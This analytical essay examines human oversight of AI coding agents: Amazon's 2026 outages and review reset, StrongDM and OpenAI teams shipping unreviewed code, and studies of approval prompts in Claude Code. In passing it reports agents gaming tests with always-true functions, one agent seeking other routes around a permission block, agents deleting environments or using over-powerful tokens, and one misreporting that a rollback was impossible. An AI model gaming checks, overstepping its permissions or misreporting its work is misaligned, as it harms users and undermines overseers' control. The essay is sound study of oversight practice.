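Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in a single week, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). On 2 March, customers saw incorrect delivery times at checkout. NDTV reported that, according to internal documents obtained by Business Insider, the incident caused about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders, and Amazon's AI assistant Q was part of the cause. On 5 March, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for about six hours. Amazon lost 6.3 million orders as a result, according to the documents.

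Amazon's retail technology teams discussed the incidents at their weekly meeting on 10 March. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that a briefing for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The Financial Times saw two versions of the document and reported that someone had removed the reference to AI before the meeting. That person may have been hiding an embarrassing fact or correcting an early guess.

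Amazon then published its second correction of the newspaper in three weeks. The accounts differ on three points.

| Question | Internal documents, as reported in the press | Amazon's public answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did AI contribute to the outages? | AI-assisted changes were one factor in incidents since the third quarter of 2025 | One incident that week involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code |
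| What caused the 5 March outage? | Someone released a change without the formal documentation and approval process | "A software code deployment" |
| Must senior engineers approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues? | Yes | No |

On the first question, both answers could be true, because the briefing concerned several months of incidents while Amazon's denial covered one week. "AI-assisted" is also broader than "AI-written". In the one incident that Amazon connects with AI, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. If the engineer typed the change by hand, AI assisted it but wrote none of it. Amazon nevertheless described the cause as "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with its own account of the bad advice.

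Tom's Hardware repeated a Financial Times report that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the retail site's technology, had told staff that senior engineers must now approve AI-assisted changes before deployment. Amazon contradicts this, saying it introduced no such requirement. Managers may have considered the rule and dropped it, but no public document settles the matter.

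It would also have been hard to decide which changes the rule covered. An engineer who asks an assistant to explain an error message and then writes the fix alone has arguably made an AI-assisted change. If engineers had to wait for a senior colleague whenever they admitted using AI, some would stop admitting it. The rule would also have required senior review for a junior engineer's harmless spelling correction but not for a senior engineer's risky checkout change.

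### What the 90-day reset required

Amazon's internal plan, as Business Insider reported it, avoided that problem by choosing changes according to the system they affected. For 90 days, stricter rules would apply to about 335 "Tier-1" systems, those whose failure directly affects shoppers. These included ordering and payments, according to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. Treadwell called the measures "controlled friction". Engineers working on these systems had to:

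- get two people to review their work before making a code change
- document the change and obtain approval in an internal tool
- pass automated checks based on Amazon's central reliability rules

Directors and vice presidents would also audit changes to production, according to Particle.news' *Amazon Imposes 90-Day Code Safety Reset After Retail Outages*. The reset's rules applied whether or not an engineer had used AI, so Amazon could truthfully deny having new approval rules for AI users. The reset singled out changes with a high possible loss, L in the earlier formula.

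The second reviewer would probably have done little to prevent the 5 March outage, because the change bypassed the approval process and could have bypassed a second approval too. Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'* lists bypassed authorization, data corruption and weak safeguards in the systems that control other systems among the causes that Treadwell identified. To prevent such bypasses, the deployment software has to refuse any change that lacks a recorded approval. Amazon required engineers to use its documentation tool, but it is not publicly known whether they could still release a change without it.

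The 2 March outage is probably the one involving the outdated wiki, since Amazon links only one incident to an AI tool. A reviewer who knew the wiki was out of date could have stopped the change, but one who checked the change against the same wiki or asked the same assistant would have found no discrepancy. Comparing delivery dates for a sample of orders before and after the change would have given the reviewer independent evidence, which is also what Moonwell needed for its prices.

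Amazon also acknowledged that its systems had let the engineer's error spread further than it should have. Releasing changes gradually limits such damage. If the faulty change reached every shopper and caused 120,000 lost orders, releasing it to 1% of shoppers for the same time would have caused about 1,200. This works even if no reviewer understands the fault, but a person or an automatic alarm still has to notice the lost orders and stop the release.

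### What two reviewers add and what they cost

A second reviewer adds less protection than the first. If each reviewer independently catches 50% of harmful changes, two together catch 75%. But each may check less carefully because a colleague is also checking. If each then catches only 30%, the pair catches 51%, hardly more than one careful reviewer.

The reviews can still be worth their cost for a company of Amazon's size. Suppose each of the 335 systems has ten changes a week and each change needs two 20-minute reviews. Reviewing would take about 2,230 hours a week, the working time of 56 engineers, and at $100 an hour would cost $2.9 million over 13 weeks. Suppose also that Amazon earns $5 on an order and that half the customers whose orders failed come back later. An outage like that of 5 March would then cost about $15.8 million, so the reviews would pay for themselves if they had at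 least an 18% chance of preventing one during those 13 weeks.

On the same assumptions, preventing an outage like the one on 2 March would save only $300,000, so the case for the reset depends on preventing rare, very large failures. These figures are invented, except for the numbers of systems and lost orders, and they leave out the cost of delaying 3,350 changes a week, nearly all of them harmless.

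Quinn objected that the December peer-review rule required experienced reviewers, whom Amazon had been laying off. This objection applies even more strongly to the reset. Roytburg counts about 14,000 corporate job cuts in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon confirms job cuts impacting hundreds of employees in retail unit* that later cuts reached the retail engineering teams.

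Amazon could easily spare 56 engineers, but a reviewer needs to know the system being changed. Someone who knows the payment system may not notice a mistake in how delivery dates are calculated. In a team of eight, every change has seven possible reviewers who know the system. If three people leave, every change has four possible reviewers, and they have more work of their own.

### Whether the reset worked

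If the reset started around the time of the March meeting, it ended in early June 2026. No public report shows whether Amazon then dropped the two-reviewer rule, kept it, or replaced it with the "deterministic and agentic safeguards" (fixed automatic checks and AI-driven ones) that Treadwell had promised. Amazon also has not published incident figures from before and after the reset.

Even those figures could be misleading, because Amazon imposed the rules after an unusually bad week. Suppose the site normally has one severe outage every two weeks and then has four in one week. Over the following months it would average half an outage a week, a fall of almost 90%, even if the new rules had no effect. Engineers might also make fewer changes because of the extra work, which would reduce outages without making each change safer.

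A better test would compare severe incidents per thousand changes on the 335 systems with the rate on Amazon's other systems over the same period. Even that test could not separate the effect of the second reviewer from that of the documentation, automated checks and audits, because Amazon introduced them together. The reset shows what Amazon's managers thought would help in an emergency, but it provides no evidence that mandatory review reduced outages.

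### Brandwine's case against repeated approval

In June 2026, Eric Brandwine, a vice president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, told The Register that having a human in the loop "isn't necessarily the gold standard". He said people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions do a good job at first, then an okay job, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* gives his remarks at length.

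Brandwine compared the approver to an emergency room nurse who responds to every alarm on the first day, starts to ignore them after weeks of false ones, and eventually misses a real emergency. He calls this "normalization of deviance", a subject he had discussed publicly since 2017. People take a shortcut, nothing terrible happens, and the shortcut becomes normal practice.

He was talking about action approval, and the reset required code review, so his argument doesn't show that the reset was a mistake. But a code reviewer's attention can fade too. Suppose one change in 1,000 would cause a serious outage. Someone who reviews 15 changes a week would see a dangerous one about every 67 weeks. Most reviewers would see none in the 90 days, so a reviewer who had stopped reading carefully would usually have the same record as one who hadn't.

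Brandwine proposes "accountability end to end", in which whoever deploys an agent remains responsible for what it does, even if nobody approves each step. Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, so a log can show that an agent acted on an employee's behalf, rather than that the employee acted directly. After an outage, investigators can then tell whether to correct the agent's permissions or talk to the employee about a command they typed themselves.

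Amazon combines this with three layers of limits on what agents can do:

- fixed rules that prohibit destructive actions
- a maximum set of permissions for each agent
- narrower permissions generated for the task in hand

For example, an agent upgrading one database might be able to change that database but not delete it or touch any other.

Brandwine's own example of why agents need such limits closely resembles what Kiro reportedly did in December. An agent that has to upgrade a database can keep trying to delete and recreate it. If it is told only that it lacks permission, it looks for another way to do the same thing. Brandwine said that Amazon got "dramatically better results" by telling the agent that the action was forbidden because it would disrupt production, but he didn't quantify the improvement. Like any instruction in a prompt, the explanation can supplement the limits but not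 replace them.

Another weakness of replacing approval with accountability is that accountability takes effect only after the damage. Fear of blame may persuade engineers to set narrow permissions, but it cannot restore a deleted environment. Engineers could also be held responsible for decisions they had no chance to see. According to The Next Web, IBM has warned that putting a human in the loop can amount to "liability laundering". Brandwine's alternative could have the same effect if a company gives its agents broad access and then blames whoever started them. In its public replies about both the December and March incidents, Amazon blamed "user error" for the failure it connected with an AI tool.

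Amazon also has a financial interest in this argument. *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) points out that Amazon sells services for running agents, and that customers can run far more of them if nobody has to approve every action. That is a reason to ask Amazon for measurements, but the problem Brandwine describes is real whether or not Amazon profits from the solution.

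### The agent that investigates but does not repair

By August 2026, the team that runs Kiro's own servers was using an agent with read-only access to AWS accounts to investigate incidents, while the engineer on call decided what to do (Somarouthu, 2026, *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*). When an alarm opens a ticket, a program starts an agent session. The agent searches logs and other records for the cause, then posts its findings on the ticket.

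One alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, when responses from an AI model were stalling partway through. Less than 14 minutes later, the agent had narrowed the cause to a software bug or a problem with adding capacity and recommended a next step. The engineer read the findings and replied in one sentence, saying whether to escalate the problem or address the bug.

The agent only read information in 96.9% of its tool calls. At that rate, about six calls in a 200-call investigation would do something else, and the team can require approval for those. Asking a person about all 200 would produce the repetition that Brandwine describes. But one call is enough to delete an environment, so the protection comes from the agent's limited access, as with Replit's read-only copy of live data. That protection would fail if the agent found a more powerful token, as PocketOS's agent did.

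The engineer's decision is also harder to make without thinking than an ordinary approval, because the engineer must choose between two courses of action, while a permission request usually has an obvious "yes". Each of the agent's claims links to the query that produced it, so the engineer can check the evidence without repeating the whole investigation. For very ambiguous judgments, the system queries models from three companies and treats disagreement as a reason to gather more evidence. An engineer could still come to accept every diagnosis after months of good ones, particularly in the middle of the night.

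The team also reviews what the agent learns. The agent has 107 written playbooks for different kinds of incident and drafts new ones, which engineers review much as they do code. It also receives the engineers' past corrections in every new session. Somarouthu admits that the system for saving such lessons once accepted whatever text was pending. Checking the lessons is a good use of an engineer's time because a wrong one can affect every later incident, while a wrong diagnosis affects only one.

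This is a team's account of its own product, and no public information connects the product's design with the December outage, which affected a different service. The account still shows a safer way to use the same agent. With read-only access to Cost Explorer, Kiro could still have recommended deleting and recreating the environment, but an engineer would have had to carry out the deletion and might have noticed that customers were using it.

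### Responsibility in Amazon's revised engineering guideline

Amazon revised its role guideline for software engineers in autumn 2026. In the accompanying memo, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) argues that Amazon should judge engineers by long-term outcomes for customers, the business and their teams, whichever tools they use. This implies that engineers are as responsible for the effects of AI-written code as for those of code they typed themselves. But the principle is about assessing engineers and does not establish who must approve a change.

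Terkowitz also describes common measures of AI use and output, including the number of code reviews, as deeply flawed. Rewarding engineers for completing more reviews would encourage them to approve changes faster. Yet *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)* (Neely, 2026) reports that the memo also recommends looking at the lowest tenth of AI adoption to find teams that are not embracing the tools. Teams under pressure to use more AI may produce more code that needs review. Teams also gain recognition for speed. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that one AWS team took a new AI model from concept to public release in less than a week.

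Judging engineers by outcomes is fairer than counting their reviews, but it can overlook good reviewing. If a reviewer spends an hour on a checkout change and catches a fault that would have lost six million orders, managers see only an ordinary day and a late release. To recognise that work, they would have to record the serious faults that reviewers find before release, and occasionally re-examine approved changes for faults that reviewers missed.

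## Teams that ship code no person has read

While Amazon was adding reviewers, a few teams were working without them. In July 2025, three people at StrongDM formed a team to build software without writing code by hand. The team now forbids people to write or review code. StrongDM sells software that controls which employees can access which of a company's systems, so it has dropped human review in an area where the common rule most clearly calls for it.

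### StrongDM's software factory

The team calls its system a software factory. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (2026), by StrongDM's chief technology officer, Justin McCarthy, describes how it developed. At first the agents made little progress. When the team added tests, the agents took shortcuts, such as writing a function that always returns "true" to pass a narrow test. They could also rewrite any test stored with the code.

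The team therefore keeps many of its checks outside the code base, in what it calls scenarios. A scenario describes a complete task from a user's point of view. For example, a new employee in finance might ask for access to a spreadsheet and get it. The factory works in a cycle:

1. People write a specification, the scenarios and any constraints.
2. Agents write the software.
3. Simulated users work through the scenarios.
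4. A language model judges whether each attempt would have satisfied the user.
5. The agents revise the software, and the cycle repeats.

McCarthy uses "satisfaction" for the share of attempts that would probably satisfy the user. It replaces a simple pass or fail, partly because much of StrongDM's software contains AI agents, which may handle the same request differently each time.

The software manages permissions across services such as Slack, Google Drive and Okta, which handles company logins. Running thousands of scenarios an hour against the real services would exceed their usage limits, and some failures would be dangerous to cause on purpose. So the team had agents build working copies of six services. Simon Willison, who saw the system in October 2025, explains in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (2026) that the agents worked from each service's public documentation.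 Jay Taylor, who created the copies, wanted each to work with the service's popular client libraries, the ready-made code that other programs use to connect to it.

### What the scenarios can miss

A high satisfaction score can hide a serious fault. Suppose 990 of 1,000 attempts satisfy the user. The software is probably ready if the other ten were slow answers, but not if they left dismissed employees with access to payroll files. The score is 99% in both cases, so the team would need some scenarios to succeed every time, like the blockers in FrontierCode.

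Scenarios also become less informative with use, like the tests in any agent loop, because StrongDM's agents keep revising the software until the scenarios pass. This can happen even if the agents never read the scenarios. A fresh set, run once before release, would give a better estimate of how the software handles requests that nobody planned for.

The copied services may share the agents' mistakes too. If agents misread how Okta reports a suspended account and build the mistake into both the copy and StrongDM's own software, the two will work together, but the software will fail with the real Okta. Client libraries offer some protection because the agents did not write them, but a library mainly shows whether a reply has the right form, not whether Okta would have let that person in.

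### What StrongDM has published

According to McCarthy, a team that spends less than $1,000 a day per engineer on tokens, the units in which AI companies bill for model use, has room for improvement. Willison put this at $20,000 a month per engineer and said the method would interest him far less at that price. The same $1,000 would pay for ten hours of code review at $100 an hour, more than a full-time reviewer's workday. The method therefore pays off only if agents produce good software much faster than engineers could write and read it.

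The team has released two pieces of software. The first, Attractor, is the factory's central coding agent. It consists of three documents and no code, and users have their own coding agent build the program from the documents. The second, cxdb, stores agents' conversations and results and has about 32,000 lines of code. Outsiders can inspect both, but neither is the permissions software.

McCarthy gives no defect rates, outage counts or delivery times. StrongDM repeats in its marketing that its agents work "without hand-tuning or human review", but there is little public evidence of how the factory has performed since February 2026.

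A team would need a long run of harmless changes to show that review is unnecessary. In the earlier invented example, reviewing a login change cost $60 and caught half of harmful changes, each of which would cause a $500,000 loss. At those values, review costs more than it saves only when fewer than one change in about 4,200 is harmful. After n changes with none harmful, a team can be 95% confident that the true rate is below roughly 3/n, so it would need about 12,500 harmless changes in a row.

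### OpenAI's product with few merge gates

An OpenAI team went almost as far with a less sensitive product. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a test version of a product that hundreds of OpenAI's staff have used. From late August 2025, Codex wrote every line of it, including the tests and documentation. Five months later the project had about a million lines and 1,500 merged pull requests. Three engineers directed the agents at first, and the team later grew to seven. OpenAI estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand, though nobody built a version by hand to compare.

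People on the team may review pull requests but don't have to. The agent reviews its own change, asks other agents to review it and revises it until they all approve. It often merges the change itself. Few checks can block a merge, and when a test fails intermittently, the team often deals with it in a later run instead of delaying the change.

The three engineers could not have read all million lines even if they had tried. At 300 lines an hour, the rate assumed earlier, that would take about 3,300 hours, and three engineers together work about 2,600 hours in five months.

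Lopopolo defends the loose merging by saying that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". He says it would be irresponsible where agents produce less. But however much the agents produce, his argument holds only if a bad change does little harm before it is corrected, which is likely with an internal tool.

The team does restrict how the agents structure the code. Each part of the product has a fixed set of layers, from data types to the user interface, and automatic checks reject code that makes one layer depend on another in a forbidden direction. The error message includes instructions for the agent to fix the problem. Login code may connect to the rest of the product only through a single interface, which also leaves a person much less to inspect.

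Unread code still took up the engineers' time. Agents copied weak patterns already in the project, and the team used to spend every Friday cleaning up. It then wrote its preferences down as rules. Background agents now look for violations and propose fixes, most of which a person can review in under a minute. Lopopolo says the team does not yet know how coherent the code's structure will remain over several years.

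### How a review queue grows

The main argument for merging without review is that agents can produce changes faster than people can read them. On a hypothetical team, agents produce 30 changes a day and the only reviewer can read 16, so the backlog grows by 14 a day. If only a fifth of the changes need human review, the reviewer gets six a day and can read them all.

| End of working day | Waiting if all 30 need review | Time to clear the queue | Waiting if six need review |
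|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 0.9 days | 0 |
| 5 | 70 | 4.4 days | 0 |
| 20 | 280 | 17.5 days | 0 |

A second reviewer would raise capacity to 32 changes a day, which looks sufficient. But changes arrive irregularly, and some take much longer to read than others. In the simplest queueing model, the average number of changes waiting or under review is

ρ / (1 − ρ)

where ρ is the share of reviewing capacity in use. With two reviewers, ρ is 30/32, or about 94%, so 15 changes are in the queue on average and each takes about half a working day to get through. With one reviewer and six changes a day, ρ is 37.5%. The average is then 0.6 changes, and each takes about 50 minutes.

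A single reviewer could also keep up with all 30 changes a day by spending 16 minutes on each instead of 30, but would probably catch fewer faults. Suppose the team makes 3,000 changes over 100 days, and 1% of them are harmful. Six of the harmful changes are among the 600 that could do serious damage, and each of those six would cost $50,000. The other 24 would cost $500 each.

| What the reviewer does | Share of harmful changes caught | Loss prevented |
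|---|---|---|
| Skims all 3,000 changes | 20% | $62,400 |
| Reads the 600 high-risk changes carefully | 60% of those six | $180,000 |

The careful reviewer misses all 24 cheap faults, which cost $12,000 in total, but still prevents nearly three times as much loss. The sorting does not have to be very accurate, because skimming everything would be better only if about two-thirds of the dangerous changes were wrongly labelled low-risk.

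This is a reason to review fewer changes rather than none. A team in this position that dropped human review completely would save the reviewer's time but lose the $180,000 of protection, unless its automated checks could catch the same faults.

### Evidence on speed and failures

The studies that give a broader picture all come from sources with a stake in the subject. Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) uses work records from software that Faros sells to track engineering and AI spending. New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding report* (2026) is a survey commissioned by a company that sells monitoring software. Stokel-Walker's *AI code causes real world production outages* (2026) summarises a survey commissioned by the debugging company Undo. The research firm Coleman Parkes carried out that survey, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure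 Rates* (2026).

The fourth study, *2025 State of AI Assisted Software Development* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025), is from DORA, a research programme at Google, which sells AI coding tools. It draws on a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals and more than 100 hours of qualitative data.

| Study | Sample and method | Speed | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faros (vendor) | Two years of work records from 22,000 developers, analysed in March 2026 | 34% more tasks finished per developer | 58% more incidents a month |
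| DORA (Google) | Worldwide survey, 2025 | AI use goes with faster delivery | AI use goes with less stable delivery |
| New Relic (vendor) | Online survey of 200 US managers and executives, 2026 | 63% report modestly higher revenue from faster delivery | 78% report more incidents |
| Undo (vendor) | Survey of 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies, July and August 2026 | 79% release no faster than before AI | 81% had an AI-linked incident in six months |

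Faros compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. Pull requests merged with no review by a person or an agent rose by 31.3%. If that figure refers to the share of all merges, a team that had merged 10 in every 100 changes without review would now merge about 13. If it is a count, part of the rise comes from having more changes, since merges per developer also rose by 16.2%.

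Among changes that did get a review, the median time in review rose by 441.5%. This supports the view that review is a bottleneck, although the changes were also about 51% larger, so some of the extra time may have gone into reading more code.

Faros's most alarming figure, a 242.7% rise in incidents per pull request, is harder to interpret. If monthly incidents rose by 57.9% and merges by 16.2%, incidents per merge should have risen by only about 36%. The three figures probably average over different teams, and a team that starts with very few incidents can show a huge percentage increase. It is safer to conclude that incidents rose than that each change became more than three times as risky.

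Faros and DORA disagree about who is at risk. DORA found that AI magnifies an organization's existing strengths and weaknesses, so good engineering practices should protect a company. Faros found the same decline in quality at companies with strong practices. It argues that its records show events that survey respondents may not yet have noticed. But Faros's comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from the effects of anything else that changed at those companies over the two years.

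DORA's newest publication, *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), is a guide to calculating costs and returns, not a new survey. It tells companies to expect an initial dip in productivity, partly because of a "verification tax", the time developers spend checking generated code. In one of its examples, a developer writes code much faster with AI, but the code then piles up waiting for a manual security review.

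More recent data suggests that teams are adapting. The testing company CircleCI examined more than 22 million automated build and test runs from August 2026. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (2026), published in its newsletter Confident Commit, reports that the success rate on teams' main code had recovered from a five-year low and that developers were fixing broken builds sooner. Most teams were still not delivering faster, and unfinished work was growing. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the number of changes Spotify merged each month more than doubled, and that the company reworked its testing, monitoring and ability to roll back changes in response.

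### The missing link between unread code and failures

None of these studies shows that the unreviewed changes caused the later failures. Faros found that unreviewed merges and incidents both increased as teams used more AI. But it did not trace incidents to the changes that caused them, so most of the incidents could have come from code that somebody had read.

In New Relic's survey, 94% of respondents rated AI code better than human code at review, and 62% said their teams often or always trust it enough to ship it without line-by-line checking. New Relic suggests that this trust may explain the rise in incidents, but it does not compare incidents on those teams with incidents on the others. Undo's respondents said that 35% of AI-written code reaches production before the team fully understands it, which is also a managers' estimate rather than a measurement.

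Linking each incident to the change that caused it would not show whether review prevents incidents, because teams choose which changes to leave unread. Suppose a company skips review for corrections to its help pages and reviews every payment change. The reviewed changes would cause more incidents even if every review helped. A fair test would take changes of similar risk and choose at random which ones a person reads.

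If 1% of unread changes cause an incident and review halves that rate, such a test would need about 4,700 changes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The team with 30 changes a day would need more than a year. A large company could finish in weeks, and could start with changes where a mistake would do little harm.

### What people lose when nobody reads the code

People who want to drop code review can point to failures it did not prevent. Cloudflare's experts missed a well-known check, and Moonwell's reviewers approved a price of $1.12. New Relic's respondents thought AI code looked better than human code, which suggests its faults are hard to spot by reading it. A test in which a simulated user tries to open a forbidden file could expose such a fault even when the code looks tidy.

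Code review catches faults, but it also helps somebody besides the author understand how the software works. When an agent is the author, the reviewer may be the only person who understands it. Mark Williamson, Undo's chief technology officer, told Stokel-Walker that an engineer responsible for code an agent wrote in seconds may never know it as well as earlier engineers knew the code they wrote. The risk is greatest in old systems, where much of the knowledge about how the parts fit together exists only in experienced engineers' heads.

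That knowledge matters most when something unusual breaks. Suppose a hospital's access system locks everyone out. An agent might find the cause in minutes. But if its first two repairs fail, an engineer who knows that the system checks a list of suspended accounts at midnight can start by looking there. An engineer who has never seen the code could ask an agent to explain it, but the explanation may be wrong. Replit's agent, for example, wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible.

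Charity Majors, co-founder of the monitoring company Honeycomb, accepts much of the case against code review but doesn't recommend that teams drop it now. In *AI demands more engineering discipline. Not less* (2026), she writes that people are bad at spotting small details and get used to repetition. Her main argument is that code used to be slow and expensive to produce, so teams reused and maintained it, but now they can throw it away and generate it again. However, for most of computing history, people learned how software worked mainly by writing it.

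When agents write the code, a team no longer gains that understanding as a by-product and has to make an effort to get it. This is one reason faster generation calls for more discipline. Majors thinks engineers have always relied too much on reading code and too little on observing how the system behaves for real users. Her company sells tools for observing this, but the point also fits Moonwell's error, which was easier to see in the price than in the code.

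A team can therefore read code without understanding the system, or the reverse. A reviewer who skims 30 changes a day may remember almost none of them. An engineer who has read only the design, but has watched the system under load and practised recovering it from a failure, may be much more useful during an outage. Lopopolo's team keeps its plans and the reasons for its decisions alongside the code, mainly so that agents can find them, but a new engineer could learn from them too. A team can check how well its engineers understand the system by asking one to predict what it will do when, say, Okta stops responding, and then testing the prediction on a copy of the system.

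Someone has to answer for the software even if nobody read its code. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* argues that StrongDM's approach inverts the way people assign responsibility for software, and that existing regulation is not ready for it. A pull request approval at least names a person, although that person may barely have looked at the code. In StrongDM's factory, people still choose the scenarios and constraints, so a named engineer could take responsibility for those instead. If a dismissed employee kept access to payroll files, investigators could ask that engineer whether any scenario had covered dismissals and, if not, why the software was released without one.

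## Approval prompts in coding agents

A team that stops reading the code its agents write still has to decide what those agents may do while writing it. Many developers use action approval, where they accept or reject each request individually, and they may do this dozens of times a day.

### What triggers a prompt

According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code in Manual mode asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, but not before reading files in the project. For example, if Claude Code tries to install a package, the developer sees the command and can approve it once, tell Claude Code to stop asking about such commands, switch to auto mode, or refuse.

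Other modes change what the developer has to answer.

| Mode | What the agent can do without asking |
|---|---|
| Manual | Read files and run read-only commands |
| Accept edits | Also edit, move and delete files in the project folder |
| Plan | Explore the project, but not edit it until the user approves a plan |
| Auto | Anything that a second model, the classifier, doesn't block |
| Don't ask | Read-only and pre-approved actions; Claude Code refuses the rest |
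| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything |

Users can also write rules for particular commands. An allow rule approves them in advance, an ask rule forces a prompt, and a deny rule blocks them in every mode. Claude Code itself enforces these rules, as Anthropic points out, so they can stop a command, which PocketOS's written instructions could not do. But a rule matches the wording of a command, so the agent may get around it by using another command that does the same thing.

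Manual mode was the default until August 2026, when Anthropic began replacing it with auto mode.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents.

Neither figure proves that people approve commands carelessly. If 99% of requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. Users may also reject a plan just because they prefer another design, while they have little reason to reject a command that runs the tests. Measuring how carefully people review requests requires knowing which requests were dangerous.

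Anthropic set up such a test, hiring 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). The testers refused only six commands that auto mode missed, so requiring both approvals would have raised the share caught to just 89.6%.

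Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is the approval fatigue that Amazon's Brandwine described. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through prompts fastest.

A fall of that size can make a prompt no longer worth answering. Suppose a command has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a $50,000 loss, an expected loss of $5. At $100 an hour for a developer's time, a ten-second review costs about 28 cents. The review saves 85 cents on average if the developer catches 17% of dangerous commands, but only 25 cents, less than it costs, if the developer catches 5%.

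The testers' own code was not at risk, and a developer working on a live database might check more carefully. Anthropic also sells the alternative to the prompts it was testing. Even so, the commands were clearly dangerous, and the testers knew someone was evaluating them.

Many users were already skipping the prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written at least one allow rule for shell commands. Many of these rules covered every Python or Node program, which in effect allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Without auto mode, these users might have had no check at all.

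### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users approve fewer actions individually but interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. New users interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), while experienced users did so in about 9%.

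Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users supervise differently rather than less. That is possible, but they may also set harder tasks that need more correction. By contrast, The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* treats the increase as minor and concludes that these users don't intervene much more often.

Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude itself sorted the interruptions into these groups, and the data came from a time when new users had to approve actions unless they changed the settings.

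Like other forms of watching, interrupting comes too late for a command that does its damage in seconds, as the one at PocketOS did.

### What 203 developers reported

Usage records show what people clicked but not how closely they looked. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed developers who were using coding agents. They recruited them in August and September 2026 through social media, referrals and the paid survey platform Prolific. They kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing incomplete, duplicate, rushed and suspicious ones.

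About half of the respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other respondents, a difference that could be due to chance. A manager who reads a developer's pull request comments therefore learns little about how that developer answers approval prompts.

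The survey covered seven types of action. The share of respondents who often approved an action without close review ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other secrets to 36% for access to the internet and other outside services.

Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how long and how often people had used agents. This suggests that another warning about the dangers may not help much, though it doesn't mean that learning about incidents makes people careless.

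People who inspected diffs, which are line-by-line records of code changes, were more careful about four types of action, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check before they approve.

Respondents described their habits from memory, and no one observed their decisions. Nearly two-thirds of them lived in the United States, and the sample doesn't represent developers in general. Approving a familiar command without much thought can also be reasonable. The survey is better evidence that code review and action approval are separate habits than of how often either fails.

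### What the survey means for a rule based on the kind of change

Developers broadly support the idea behind the common rule. In the survey, 65% wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 50% said they required extra human review for high-risk changes.

Respondents' settings followed the rule much less closely. They rated how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, from close supervision to independent work. For testing, 53% gave agents high autonomy, compared with 39% for security and compliance work. But the type of activity explained only 2.1% of the variation in the ratings, while differences between developers explained 27.6%, so two colleagues could give an agent very different amounts of autonomy on the same task.

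The survey asked about activities such as planning and testing, not about login or payment code, so a test for a login page would count as testing. The result therefore doesn't show that the kind of change is a poor guide to risk. Some of the remaining 70.3% of the variation may also come from developers who adjust autonomy from task to task in their own ways.

A team can't rely on each developer to apply its approval rules. If database changes need approval, the team has to put that in shared settings, or whether the agent asks for it will depend on who started the agent. Wu and colleagues recommend that teams agree which actions may run freely and which need approval. In Claude Code, an administrator can fix the starting mode for a whole organisation or turn auto mode off.

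### When more requests make a reviewer less reliable

Adding prompts for every risky-looking action could make approval worse if the reviewer tires. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled this with 125 actions that a coding agent might take, 83 of which should not run without approval:

1. A program gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100.
2. Actions below a chosen threshold run automatically, and the rest go to a reviewer.
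3. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of requests, then becomes less reliable.
4. Turan counts the dangerous actions that get through either way, then repeats the calculation with other thresholds.

The reviewer's reliability is

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where ℓ is the number of requests so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 requests and then loses two percentage points with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. The same dangerous command would always be caught as the 20th request, half the time as the 50th, and one time in five as the 70th.

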